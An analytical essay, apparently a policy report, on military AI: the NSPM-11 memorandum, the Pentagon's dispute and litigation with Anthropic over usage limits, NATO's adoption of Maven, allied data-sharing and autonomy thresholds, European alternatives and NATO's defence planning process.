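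Supporters of AI reply that it frees time for judgement. An officer who spends the morning copying coordinates between terminals isn't developing *coup d'œil*. This argument is convincing when the software takes over copying and formatting, but much less so when it weighs sources or explains why an enemy battalion has stopped. It also depends on headquarters spending the saved time on thinking, which apparently didn't happen in the Iran campaign. Airlines face a similar problem, and since 2013 the US aviation regulator has encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. A staff could likewise plan one exercise in four without the software and compare the results.

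### Mission command or a general watching the video

Better information should help mission command. A battalion commander who can see the whole brigade's position can act on the general's aim without waiting for instructions, and a general who can see what the battalion is doing has less reason to ask for reports.

Generals can also interfere in their subordinates' decisions. P. W. Singer's *Tactical Generals* (2009) describes a four-star general who spent two hours watching drone video of a compound, then ordered the strike himself and chose the size of the bomb. He was proud of this and may have chosen well, but nobody was doing the general's own work during those two hours.

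Lack of time used to limit micromanagement. Suppose three brigades each make eight significant decisions an hour, and a division commander needs five minutes to understand one. Understanding each hour's 24 decisions would take two hours, so the commander has to delegate. If a language model cuts the briefing to one minute per decision, all 24 take only 24 minutes. The commander could then micromanage, but it would still be unwise because the summaries leave out whatever the brigades know but didn't type in.

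Subordinates who are used to asking first will also be slow to act when jamming cuts the link, which is when mission command matters most. Matei and Reed's proposal to give each level only the data it needs would help, although a general can usually order the staff to switch on the full feed. Exercises that cut the link without warning would show whether subordinates can still decide. Headquarters could also count how often senior officers overrule subordinates and how often that improves the result.

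### NSPM-11 and the chain of command

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026 to speed up the use of AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals" through whom authority passes. An AI agent isn't an individual, so under this definition it can carry out orders but can't be part of the chain of command.

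Under the memorandum, commanders and agency heads remain "responsible and accountable", but the obligations in that paragraph concern only free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' privacy. They don't cover a foreign family killed by a mistaken strike. Other parts of the memorandum require AI systems to operate within the law and mention reducing harm to civilians, so the government hasn't abandoned its duty to them, but the memorandum gives nobody a right to sue.

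Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who co-wrote the West Point study, reads Trump's memorandum more generously in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of essays by Nguyen and Horowitz. He finds more continuity than change from the Biden memorandum it replaced and supports the emphasis on human accountability, but doubts that people will trust this White House to apply it. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the US privacy group EPIC, is harsher and dismisses the language on civil liberties as "lip service".

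The most important clause for suppliers limits their control of a system after delivery. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that US personnel depend on. No company may materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. If a company repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law permits. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

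A ban on remote kill switches is sensible, since a commander can't answer for a system that someone else can turn off during a battle. The phrase "prevent use" is less clear, because it certainly covers a hidden switch but might also cover a contract term that rules out certain uses. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about such terms.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic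 couldn't enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, with up to six months for the Pentagon to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

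Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that surveillance law didn't account for what AI makes possible. The company also had a moral reason, since it considered these limits part of why its founders created it. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

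The Pentagon's main reason was that officials who answer to voters should decide what the armed forces may lawfully do, and a supplier shouldn't have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. He also feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. AFPI, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, argued that a company may refuse the government's business but shouldn't become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

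The argument about authority is stronger than the one about sabotage. In the California case, Anthropic produced unrebutted evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model after delivery, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The remaining technical worry is that a company could train the next version to refuse certain tasks. The Pentagon tests every new model before using it, but tests can miss rare behaviour. If a model refused one prompt in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts would show no refusals about 90% of the time. This is true of any supplier's model, so the Pentagon still has to decide which suppliers to trust.

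The government's dependence on Claude is a better argument for its position. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report citing the BBC, says the Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, after missing its end-of-August target because so many systems contained it. A supplier that takes seven months to replace has leverage even without a kill switch. But that is mainly a reason to buy from several companies, as NSPM-11 also requires, and the same concern applies equally to the companies that replaced Anthropic.

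Anthropic's position is also difficult because nobody elected the company, and phrases such as "lethal autonomous warfare" need interpreting in cases like the drone that loses its link. But a limit in a contract, unlike a refusal in the middle of a battle, is known to both sides before the sale, and the Pentagon could have declined to buy on those terms. Vinh Nguyen, the other essayist in the pair and a former AI official at the National Security Agency, asks whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress should draw the line on lawful use. He wants Congress to do it, which would leave less to settle in each negotiation.

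Two courts have reached opposite conclusions, partly because Anthropic had to challenge the Pentagon's actions under two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it due process. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, she set aside the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, other agencies' steps to carry out Trump's order, and the designation under one law. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. The government's appeal to the Ninth Circuit against her earlier, temporary order was still open in October.

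On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could designate Anthropic a supply chain risk under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority thought the built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

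For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision would let the government punish firms for refusing Pentagon demands (summarised in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former US officials from both parties supported the company, warning of a threat to all defence contractors (Vincent, 2026, DefenseScoop). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

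## How allies share AI-supported command

Since 2025, NATO's headquarters have shared an AI system, the alliance's own version of the Maven Smart System. These headquarters serve 32 governments, which have different secrecy rules, policies on the use of force and views of American technology companies.

### How NATO got Maven

NATO's communications and information agency (NCIA) completed the purchase of Palantir's Maven software on 25 March 2025. According to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), this took six months from setting out the requirement, making it one of the fastest purchases in NATO's history. The agency expected staffs to use the software to combine intelligence, targeting and planning. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) noted that the agency did not disclose the price.

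NATO saved time by buying Palantir's Maven without a competition. *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* (Rozouvan, 2025), from the defence publisher Janes, reports that the allies agreed to buy from a single source. Supreme Headquarters Allied Powers Europe (SHAPE), which runs Allied Command Operations, argued that Maven had already proved itself in nine NATO countries. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French head of Allied Command Transformation, later told POLITICO that Palantir had "no real competitor" able to deliver quickly enough, according to The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir's War AI, NATO Says*. He may be right, but NATO did not test his claim through a competition.

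Installing the Maven Smart System took longer than buying it. In August 2025 the Joint Warfare Centre (2025) described it as deployed across Allied Command Operations. But the following March, Rozouvan (2026) reported in *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System by end of May* that SHAPE and the joint force command at Brunssum in the Netherlands had it, while Norfolk was still waiting. Vice Admiral James Morley, Norfolk's deputy commander, told Janes that NATO was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

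Press reports disagree about how complete the system was by the end of 2026. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) dates full operational capability to 22 June, but Forces News wrote in late November that the system had reached initial capability earlier in the year. SHAPE's statement, republished in the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), confirms the June date but adds the word "technical". The agency certified that the software met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements, and NATO's Security Accreditation Board cleared it for the alliance's classified network. "Initial" is therefore wrong, because the software was finished and approved in June. However, NATO had not finished the roll-out, as SHAPE expected further installation at its subordinate headquarters.

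### Who uses it, and what exercises have shown

Everyone in Allied Command Operations can use Maven, and NATO expects to extend it to the rest of the organisation. AFCEA, an association of military communications specialists, reports more than 10,000 users in *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. The SHAPE team in charge, Colonel Arnel David's Task Force Maven, had eight people. By June 2026 it had connected 15 existing NATO systems to Maven, David said in AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026). Staff officers also build their own applications on the software, and had made about 50 by then.

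Staffs first tried the system in May 2025, during the exercise STEADFAST DETERRENCE. David described STEADFAST DUEL, a larger exercise later that year, as the first real test. It was also the first exercise to train all three joint force commands at once. NRDC-ITA (2026) announced that the Italian-based corps that leads the Allied Reaction Force, NATO's quick-response force, had completed a Maven course in January 2026.

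The next STEADFAST DETERRENCE lasted nine days, ended on 13 May 2026 and involved about 8,000 people from all 32 countries. The Joint Warfare Centre's *Exercise STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026 Concludes* (2026) reports that nearly 550 staff at the centre used Maven, partly to script the exercise, and that every headquarters in Allied Command Operations was using the system.

These figures show that people from many countries can work in one system during a large exercise, but not that they worked faster or made fewer mistakes. NATO appears not to have published measurements of either. It would be useful to measure how long a target report takes to get from one country's drone to another country's gun battery, and what share of reports arrive wrong or not at all.

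### Data, procedures and permission

If a Dutch drone films a rocket launcher and an American battery is the only unit in range, the launcher's position has to reach the battery in a format its software can read. This is technical interoperability, and NATO has worked on it for decades through common standards. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, who runs the AI work in Task Force Maven, told AFCEA that the alliance's main effort to connect national networks grew out of problems in Afghanistan and has made slow, hard progress for ten years. He said his own team reaches milestones in days or weeks.

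The two staffs also need the same procedures. If the Dutch staff mark a target as "confirmed" after one sensor has seen it, but the Americans use the word only after two have, a message can mislead even if it arrives intact. Software can hide such differences. Finabel, a European centre for cooperation between armies, argues in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *One more challenge to EU unity?* that existing frameworks cover connections and data protection but not the decision rules built into each country's software. One program might rank the nearest threat first and another the most destructive, so two headquarters looking at identical maps could send their only aircraft to different places.

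Finally, the Dutch government must allow the Americans to use Dutch video for a strike, and the American battery must have authority to fire. No data format can settle either question. Tom Goffus, NATO's assistant secretary general for operations, said in November 2025 that the alliance has enough sensors to track many air threats but keeps their data in incompatible systems. In Inside Defense's *NATO official* (2025), he says "this is not a technical problem" and blames culture, among other things. That is too strong, since someone still has to build the connections. But eight people connected 15 systems in under a year, and getting permission from 32 governments is likely to take longer.

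### One satellite image and its labels

If Norway buys a commercial satellite image of an ammunition depot and wants to share it with NATO, an analyst first classifies the image, which determines the clearance a reader needs. A release officer then decides which countries may see it. Norway can also attach a caveat, a restriction on how others use the image, such as "not for targeting". NATO may not loosen any of these terms without Norway's consent.

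In the past, people had to remember such restrictions when they forwarded an email or copied a picture into a slide. NATO now has two standards that let software keep track of them. One sets out how to write a confidentiality label, and the other how to attach it to the data so that it stays with the data when shared. Task Force Maven says its system complies with both. Lubecke told AFCEA that he can tag an image so that it never appears in the targeting part of Maven, and that users therefore can no longer use it there by mistake.

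Attaching rules to each item also limits the damage when someone leaks. If each of 10,000 users had a one in 100,000 chance of leaking something in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be nearly 10%. Users can leak only the items they can open, whereas anyone who gets into an older database may see everything in it.

But hiding an image from targeting staff can also hide a reason not to strike. If the Norwegian image shows a playground beside the depot, the officer choosing targets needs to see it. A safer rule would let staff use the image to reject a target but not to propose one.

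When AI combines sources, the result is harder to share with allies. Suppose a language model summarises 20 items, each with a 95% chance of being releasable to Poland. If those chances are independent, Poland would be allowed to see all the sources for only about 36% of such summaries (0.95²⁰). Software that gives each summary the strictest label of any source will therefore withhold most of them, while ignoring the labels will reveal secrets. The practical answer is to write a separate summary for each audience using only what that audience may see, although staff in different countries will then read different accounts of the same battle.

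Allies' AI models may also contradict each other. In May 2026, Major General Paul Lynch, a British Royal Marine responsible for intelligence policy at NATO, imagined two countries whose models, each trained on national images with national labels, send a commander contradictory reports (Breaking Defense, *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel*, 2026). For example, one model might report a launcher with 90% confidence while the other reports an ordinary lorry with 75%. The commander might trust the higher number. But if the first model is right only 60% of the time when it reports 90%, because it learned from images of another region, the second report is the better one. Lynch wants allies to document how they train models and agree on what confidence level each use requires.

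He also said that commercial data mostly enters NATO through "exceptions and workarounds". In Defense News' *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (2026), he calls for new rules on data use, classification, contracts and release, which he describes as "unglamorous work". NATO adopted a Data Strategy in 2025 to promote a common approach, according to Chatham House's *For NATO's collective defence, Europe must lead on data sharing* (2025), but a Norwegian release officer would still need more specific rules to decide what to do with a particular image.

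Vandier reportedly made a similar complaint in November 2026, saying that outdated security policies hinder NATO's use of AI by limiting the sharing of classified information. Sputnik's *NATO's Military AI Hindered by Outdated Security Rules* (2026) cites a publication called Rapporteur for this account, but Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in making NATO look weak. The account is consistent with Lynch's earlier public remarks, which are better evidence. At a NATO conference in Turkey that month, Vandier also called trust "the most important thing" in sharing data and using AI agents, according to The News International's *NATO warns of security risks as AI transforms modern warfare* (2026).

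Partner countries need a security framework too. NATO (2026) announced one with Moldova on 19 November, to protect the classified information they exchange.

### Two allies with different thresholds

A caveat on an image is a simple national rule that software can enforce. In *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, independent researcher Burak Oktenli (2026) considers what happens when allies' rules on killing differ. Oktenli imagines a kill chain in which one ally requires a person to authorise each attack, another lets a weapon choose targets inside an approved area, and a third treats the same attack as self-defence that needs no special permission. If the network acts within seconds, it is unclear whose rule applies, and whether responsibility lies with the country whose weapon fired, the country whose sensors found the target, or the commander who configured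 the network.

Oktenli concedes that this is not yet a crisis. But David has said that his team is working to connect a "multinational sensor-shooter kill chain". As evidence that allies disagree, Oktenli cites a 2021 German coalition agreement that rejected lethal weapons operating entirely without human control, while US policy permits autonomous weapons subject to appropriate human judgement. The German government behind that agreement left office in 2025, so the agreement may not reflect current policy, but NATO countries also differed over autonomous weapons at the Geneva talks.

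He proposes that each state declare its threshold in a form software can read before it joins a shared system. The system would apply the strictest declared threshold by default and record which one it used. Allies would also rehearse disagreements in exercises.

Suppose ally A's drones find targets for ally B's munitions, and only A requires a person to approve each target. Under Oktenli's proposal, an officer would have to approve every strike that uses A's data. The proposal could be compared with a single strict rule for the whole alliance, or with a national veto. NATO has long used vetoes in air campaigns, where national officers can withdraw their country's aircraft from a strike that the country's rules forbid.

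| Arrangement | With ten minutes to decide | With ten seconds to decide | What allies need beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared thresholds | An officer approves any strike involving A | The system holds fire if A is involved | Rules that software can read and compare |
| One strict rule for everyone | An officer approves every strike, including B's own | The system always holds fire | Agreement among all governments |
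| National veto | A's officer can stop a strike involving A | It depends on what the system does if A's officer doesn't answer | An officer from each country on duty with a working link |

The veto works well when there is time, because A's officer can weigh facts the rules leave out. With only ten seconds, it has the same effect as adopting one ally's rule. The system follows B's looser rule if it treats the officer's silence as consent, and A's stricter rule if it treats silence as refusal.

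A single strict rule is the easiest to understand, but it restricts B even when B fights alone. Suppose the network finds 100 targets an hour, 60 of them with A's help, and each approval takes an officer three minutes. The single rule needs five officers working without a break, while declared thresholds need three. Declared thresholds lose this advantage if Oktenli's default covers every state on the network rather than only those involved in a given strike, because one cautious government would then set the rule for all 32.

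A harder problem with his plan is that "strictest" makes sense only if thresholds lie on one scale. Suppose ally A requires a person's approval but accepts a model's label at 80% confidence, while ally B needs no approval but requires 95% confidence and no building within 200 metres. Neither rule is stricter overall, so the system would have to apply all the conditions together. If A's rule allows 70 of 100 targets and B's allows 60, the combined rule might allow as few as 30. Both allies may accept that limit for attacks on supply trucks, but not when missiles are approaching a crewed ship that could be sunk while waiting for approval. States should therefore declare separate thresholds for attack and for defence.

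Software can check a 200-metre distance, but some rules require judgements it can't make, such as whether civilian harm would be excessive. The 95% figure also means little if A's and B's models calculate confidence differently, which is Lynch's problem again. An enemy who learned of the 200-metre rule would park launchers beside houses, so allies would have to keep their declarations secret, possibly even from one another.

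Declared thresholds are still the best of these options for fast engagements, provided states limit them to conditions that software can measure and keep a human veto for everything slower. They would at least reveal disagreements before a war. The allies would still have to agree in advance which government should answer for a mistake, because the record would show only which rule the system applied. The commander who approved the configuration is the natural first person to hold responsible, since nobody else can see how the national rules fit together.

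### What Europe gets from American suppliers

European allies depend on US companies to different degrees for software, models and satellite services. The software attracts the most attention. David insists that NATO has "full sovereignty" over its version of Maven because it owns the data, keeps it on its own servers and controls every update. A Palantir employee told AFCEA that the alliance also owns the software. These arrangements protect NATO's secrets and make a remote shutdown less likely, but NATO still depends on Palantir's engineers, who know the code best. If the company stopped helping, the system might run for months, but an unrepaired security flaw could eventually force NATO to disconnect it.

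The models should be easier to replace. SHAPE says its Maven can work with any AI model, and it already supports models from the French company Mistral AI and the American company Meta. A headquarters that switched models would still have to repeat its tests, because two models may produce different answers to the same question.

Satellites are much harder to replace. Ukraine relies on SpaceX's Starlink network and its military counterpart, Starshield, for battlefield communications, and restrictions on access to Starshield have raised concern about private companies' influence over military operations. Smaller allies also depend on commercial firms for satellite intelligence. NATO has begun to pool national and commercial satellite data in a programme that became operational in December 2025, according to NCIA's *The Alliance Persistent Surveillance from Space (APSS) programme reaches Initial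 Operational Capability*. The programme gives each ally more images but does not provide a European communications network.

Cloud computing presents a similar problem. Vandier blames decades of underinvestment in cloud services and computer chips. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that 22 NATO countries have committed to buying common cloud services but criticises them for following through slowly. An expert comment in RUSI's *Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* (2025) adds that allies don't agree on what makes a cloud "sovereign", which delays purchases and splits investment. One government may be satisfied if the servers are on its territory, while another may also want a supplier that isn't subject to US law.

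Policy differences make this dependence more uncomfortable. The Estonian institute ICDS (2026) argues that Europeans had assumed American weapons with AI would keep following principles the allies had agreed on. In its view, the second Trump administration dropped many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy because of competition with China. It cites NSPM-11 and a new Pentagon strategy as signs that Washington now puts speed first and rejects regulatory constraints, while Europeans care more about safe, transparent and accountable use.

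The contrast is real but somewhat overstated. NSPM-11 still requires AI systems to operate within the law, and European armed forces also want to adopt AI quickly. Europe's dependence on American AI would be a problem even if the two sides agreed on everything, because a supplier can fail or a government can change its policy. ICDS concludes that European allies must be able to use military AI, especially advanced models, without the United States, and should build an entire European AI industry to support it.

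### French, German and Danish alternatives

France has gone furthest towards a direct replacement. It developed its Arcadia system with companies including Mistral AI, Thales and Airbus. Euronews (2026) reported that the system was due for a trial in Poland in June 2026, at an annual NATO event where allies check whether their systems can exchange data. In C4ISRNET's *France readies AI-powered combat data management similar to US Maven* (2026), General Benoît Desmeulles, who commands a French army corps, describes a "sovereign" equivalent of Maven that should be available for exercises in September 2027. This is probably the same project as Arcadia, though he declined to give details.

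Germany has ruled out Palantir for now. In April, Burger (2026) reported in *Germany's military shuns Palantir for now, cyber chief tells Handelsblatt* that Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads the country's military cyber command, said it was "simply inconceivable" to give a company's staff access to the national database. By September, Germany was evaluating 30 AI tools, most of them German. According to Prothom Alo's *German military evaluating 30 AI tool for introduction from 2027*, Daum hoped for a prototype in the second quarter of 2027 and full use in 2028. The Dutch House of Representatives has also called for an alternative to Palantir within two years.

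The main argument against abandoning Maven now is that NATO has a working system, while France and Germany will need until 2027 or 2028 for theirs. Delays are common in such projects. Smaller allies may not be able to afford a national system.

Separate systems also need continual work to stay connected. Suppose five countries have their own systems alongside NATO's, and each of the six gets a new version every 90 days, as Maven did during its early development. Testing each of the roughly 24 new versions a year against the other five systems would take about 120 tests, whereas a common standard would cut that to about 24, much as a shared format would reduce testing for Ukraine's drones. According to a summary in Particle News, *NATO Mobility Chief Praises Palantir's Maven Smart as Germany Splits on Adoption*, the German general Kai Rohrschneider takes a similar view, that allies may choose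 other software if they make sure it connects to NATO's.

Using different systems also has some military value. Two models from different companies, trained on different images, are less likely to both mistake the same farm truck for a launcher, and an attack that disables one system may leave the other working. A second supplier would also give NATO more bargaining power over Palantir. All these benefits depend on the systems being able to exchange data. GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence* argues that, for NATO and the European Union, competing approaches are less dangerous than drifting apart without a plan. The two organisations have trouble planning together, partly because their memberships differ and partly because of worries about duplication, as Spatafora (2026) notes in *The Union, the Star and the Eagle*.

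European allies can share a command system instead of each using a national one. NATO's land forces use SitaWare Headquarters, command software from the Danish company Systematic, under a 2024 contract. Defence Industry Europe's *NATO and Systematic achieve Initial Operating Capability* (2025) reports that it entered service in June 2025. The French Army is now introducing the same software throughout its force, according to *France joins European nations adopting Danish defense platform*, in which Systematic is advertising its own product. The purchase reduces France's dependence on American suppliers while giving its staffs a tool that allies also use. SitaWare is mainly for coordination and planning, so it replaces only part of what Maven does.

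Europe can afford a few national systems that meet NATO's standards, but copying every part of Maven in each country would waste money better spent on satellites and cloud services. Vandier's short-term goal of more control over data, intellectual property and decisions about sharing is realistic, though it won't help if a supplier leaves during a war. NATO could measure that risk by running a large exercise for several days without Palantir's engineers, then for a day without Maven, and recording which tasks its staffs could no longer do.

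## How NATO planners assess threats and technology together

The satellites, command software and air defences that NATO will have in the 2030s depend on choices its members make now, many of them through the NATO Defence Planning Process. In this process, the allies agree every four years what forces the alliance needs and which country should provide them. Lapsley and Vandier (2025), in *Why NATO’s Defence Planning Process will transform the Alliance*, admit that few people outside defence ministries have heard of it. Both have run parts of it, Lapsley as NATO's senior civilian for defence planning and Admiral Vandier as head of Allied Command Transformation.

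NATO planners have to estimate both what an enemy might do up to 20 years ahead and which weapons and software will work by then. A mistake in either estimate can leave an ally with the wrong force for a decade.

### Five steps over four years

The process has five steps, according to NATO (2025):

| Step | Who leads | Result | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political guidance | Defence Policy and Planning Committee | The number, size and kind of operations NATO should be able to run | Every four years |
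| Requirements | Allied Command Transformation, working with Allied Command Operations | One list of Minimum Capability Requirements | Every four years, or sooner for a particular capability |
| Capability targets | Allied Command Transformation, then NATO's civilian International Staff | A package of targets for each ally, which defence ministers adopt | Every four years |
| Implementation | The allies, with NATO's help | Forces, equipment and joint projects | Continuously |
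| Review | International Staff, with both strategic commands | An assessment of each ally and a report on the whole alliance | Every two years |

A hypothetical requirement for air-defence batteries shows how these steps work. The political guidance sets a "level of ambition", which *Capability Challenges of NATO Multi-Domain Operations* (Petras, 2026) gives as either one very large joint operation or two large ones and six smaller ones. Military staffs might calculate from this that NATO needs 100 batteries. They then propose a share for each ally, based on fair burden-sharing and "reasonable challenge", which roughly means that a target should be demanding but achievable. An ally with 5% of the alliance's combined economy might be asked for five batteries by 2032.

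An ally can't block its own targets. NATO decides by "consensus minus one", so the other 31 members can approve an ally's package of targets over its objection. Ministers then agree to include the targets in their national plans. NATO can't make a parliament pay for them, but it can record any shortfall. For example, if an ally has ordered only three of the batteries in its target by the next review, the International Staff will report this to the other allies, and the strategic commands will state how the shortfall affects the missions of the Supreme Allied Commander Europe.

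NATO planners draw on intelligence and technology through 14 planning domains, which help the commands work out requirements. Intelligence is one domain, science and technology is another, and command and control falls under a third. Judgements about threats also shape the political guidance, which builds on the Strategic Concept, NATO's main policy document. NATO doesn't explain publicly what happens when the domains disagree, for example when intelligence staff expect a threat in 2030 but scientists don't expect a way to counter it until 2034.

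The process has slowed down since the Cold War ended. Under its older system, which already listed advances in science and technology as a factor, NATO issued ministerial guidance every two years and set force goals for six. Lapsley and Vandier write that Russia now brings new capabilities to the battlefield in cycles as short as 12 weeks, which would allow about 17 of them in one four-year NATO planning cycle. The comparison is a little unfair, because a drone's radio can change in 12 weeks but an armoured brigade can't, and planners may revise a single requirement between planning cycles. But the targets are also old when they appear, since NATO Allied Command Transformation was preparing to divide up the requirements in 2024, a year before ministers adopted the result.

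### The 2025 targets and the Ankara summit

Defence ministers adopted the current targets on 5 June 2025. Later that month, the allies' leaders met in The Hague and approved a new spending plan based on them (NATO, 2025). Each ally is to spend 5% of its GDP on defence by 2035, with 3.5% for core military needs and 1.5% for related items such as infrastructure.

The targets are secret, but Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, outlined them in a speech published in September (NATO, 2025). He said the alliance needs five times as many air and missile defence systems, thousands more tanks and armoured vehicles, millions more artillery shells, and more drones. On the day ministers adopted the targets, he had also named command and control systems among the main gaps (NATO, 2025), and the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Policy Brief NATO* (2025) lists them among his top priorities. Overall, Lapsley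 and Vandier expected NATO to need about a third more front-line capability than it had.

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge disputes about cost. Spain's government said in June 2025 that it could meet its targets by spending 2.1% of GDP, while Rutte was convinced that it would need 3.5%. Without access to the targets, nobody can tell whether Spain has found cheaper solutions, its accounting is optimistic or NATO's estimate is too high.

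Leaders met again in Ankara on 8 July 2026. In NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration*, they announced more than $50 billion in new purchases and said they were delivering the targets in areas such as missile defence, uncrewed systems and intelligence. In one sentence directly about command systems, they said they were "developing an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models", but the declaration gives no date, budget or definition for either. The cloud may build on an existing programme, Allied Software for Cloud and Edge Services, which 16 allies and Allied Command Operations had joined by the end of 2025. The programme is meant to let national forces and NATO headquarters create, store and share classified data.

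Janes reports that groups of allies also decided at Ankara to buy GlobalEye aircraft, which carry radar and controllers who direct other aircraft, and Triton surveillance drones. Both will give headquarters more data to process. CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* notes that the allies will review their spending in 2029 in light of updated capability targets. That review will be the next test of the whole plan.

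### Planning against an enemy or for a task

According to the European Parliament's *European capability development planning* (2024), a state plans for the forces it may need to meet its objectives "or to counteract threats". Each purpose corresponds to a different planning method.

In threat-based planning, a staff names an opponent, estimates what it could attack with and works out what would stop it. NATO did this in the Cold War by counting Soviet divisions. This gives definite numbers, but a force designed against one enemy may be of little use against another. In capability-based planning, which the Pentagon officially adopted in 2001, the staff starts with a task, such as protecting a port from air attack, and asks for a force that could do it against a range of opponents. This is safer when nobody knows who the next enemy will be, but the staff can always add another opponent, so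 it is hard to say when a force is large enough.

NATO calls its planning method "threat/risk-informed, capability-based", a term that doesn't specify the balance between threat and capability. The 2025 cycle gave more weight to the threat. For about thirty years, planners had asked for forces that could fight in several kinds of scenario, while operations took place far from NATO territory. The new targets come largely from operational plans for defending the alliance against Russia. Lapsley and Vandier give the example of an ally that provides a whole corps for a particular area.

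NATO planning remains capability-based to some extent. NATO might have a template for an armoured brigade with a fixed number of tanks and guns, but an ally can propose a different mix with more drones if it achieves the same effect on the terrain where the brigade would fight. Allied Command Transformation checks the proposal with models and simulations. This is a sensible way to leave room for new technology, but the judgement then depends largely on the model's assumptions. If the model assumes that drones can always communicate, for instance, the ally with more drones will look stronger than it is.

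### What each assessment has to contain

A threat assessment usually covers capability, intent and opportunity. Capability is what an opponent could use, including stocks, production and trained people. Intent is what its leaders want and how much risk they will accept. Opportunity is whether circumstances would let the opponent act, for example because a defender has run out of air defence missiles or its main ally is busy elsewhere. ICDS's *NATO After Ankara* (2026) describes European allies and Canada filling gaps left by a declining US role, and any gap they haven't filled yet is an opportunity for an opponent.

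A threat requires all three, but they change at different speeds. A government can change its intentions in a week, whereas a new missile factory may take years to build. Planners therefore tend to give most weight to capability, which is also the easiest of the three to observe.

A technology assessment covers maturity, time to field and countermeasures. Engineers often grade maturity on a nine-point scale of technology readiness levels, from a basic principle (1) to a system that has worked in real operations (9). Time to field also includes the work that follows a successful test, such as setting up factories, training users, supplying spare parts and connecting the system to existing command systems. Countermeasures are what an opponent will do in response once it has seen the new system.

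A planner who has only the threat assessment will tend to buy more of what already exists. If the number of drones triples, the obvious response is to buy three times as many missiles to shoot them down, even if something a hundred times cheaper is two years away. A planner who has only the technology assessment may buy an impressive system that NATO does not need against any opponent, or may assume that opponents will not adapt while engineers finish it. The same cheap electronics can guide both an interceptor and the drone it is chasing, and NATO's *Emerging and disruptive technologies* describes new technologies both as a way for allies to meet their capability targets and as a source of new threats.

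### Massed drones, worked through

Russia attacked Ukraine with about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 missiles in October 2025, or nearly 24 drones for each missile. CSIS's *Russia’s Intense Air Campaign in October* puts the figures for a year earlier at about 1,900 drones and 75 missiles, or about 25 drones for each missile. The ratio alone would mislead a planner, because it hardly changed while the number of drones and missiles almost tripled. Staff who worked out requirements in 2024 were looking at a much smaller problem than the one that existed a few months after ministers adopted the targets.

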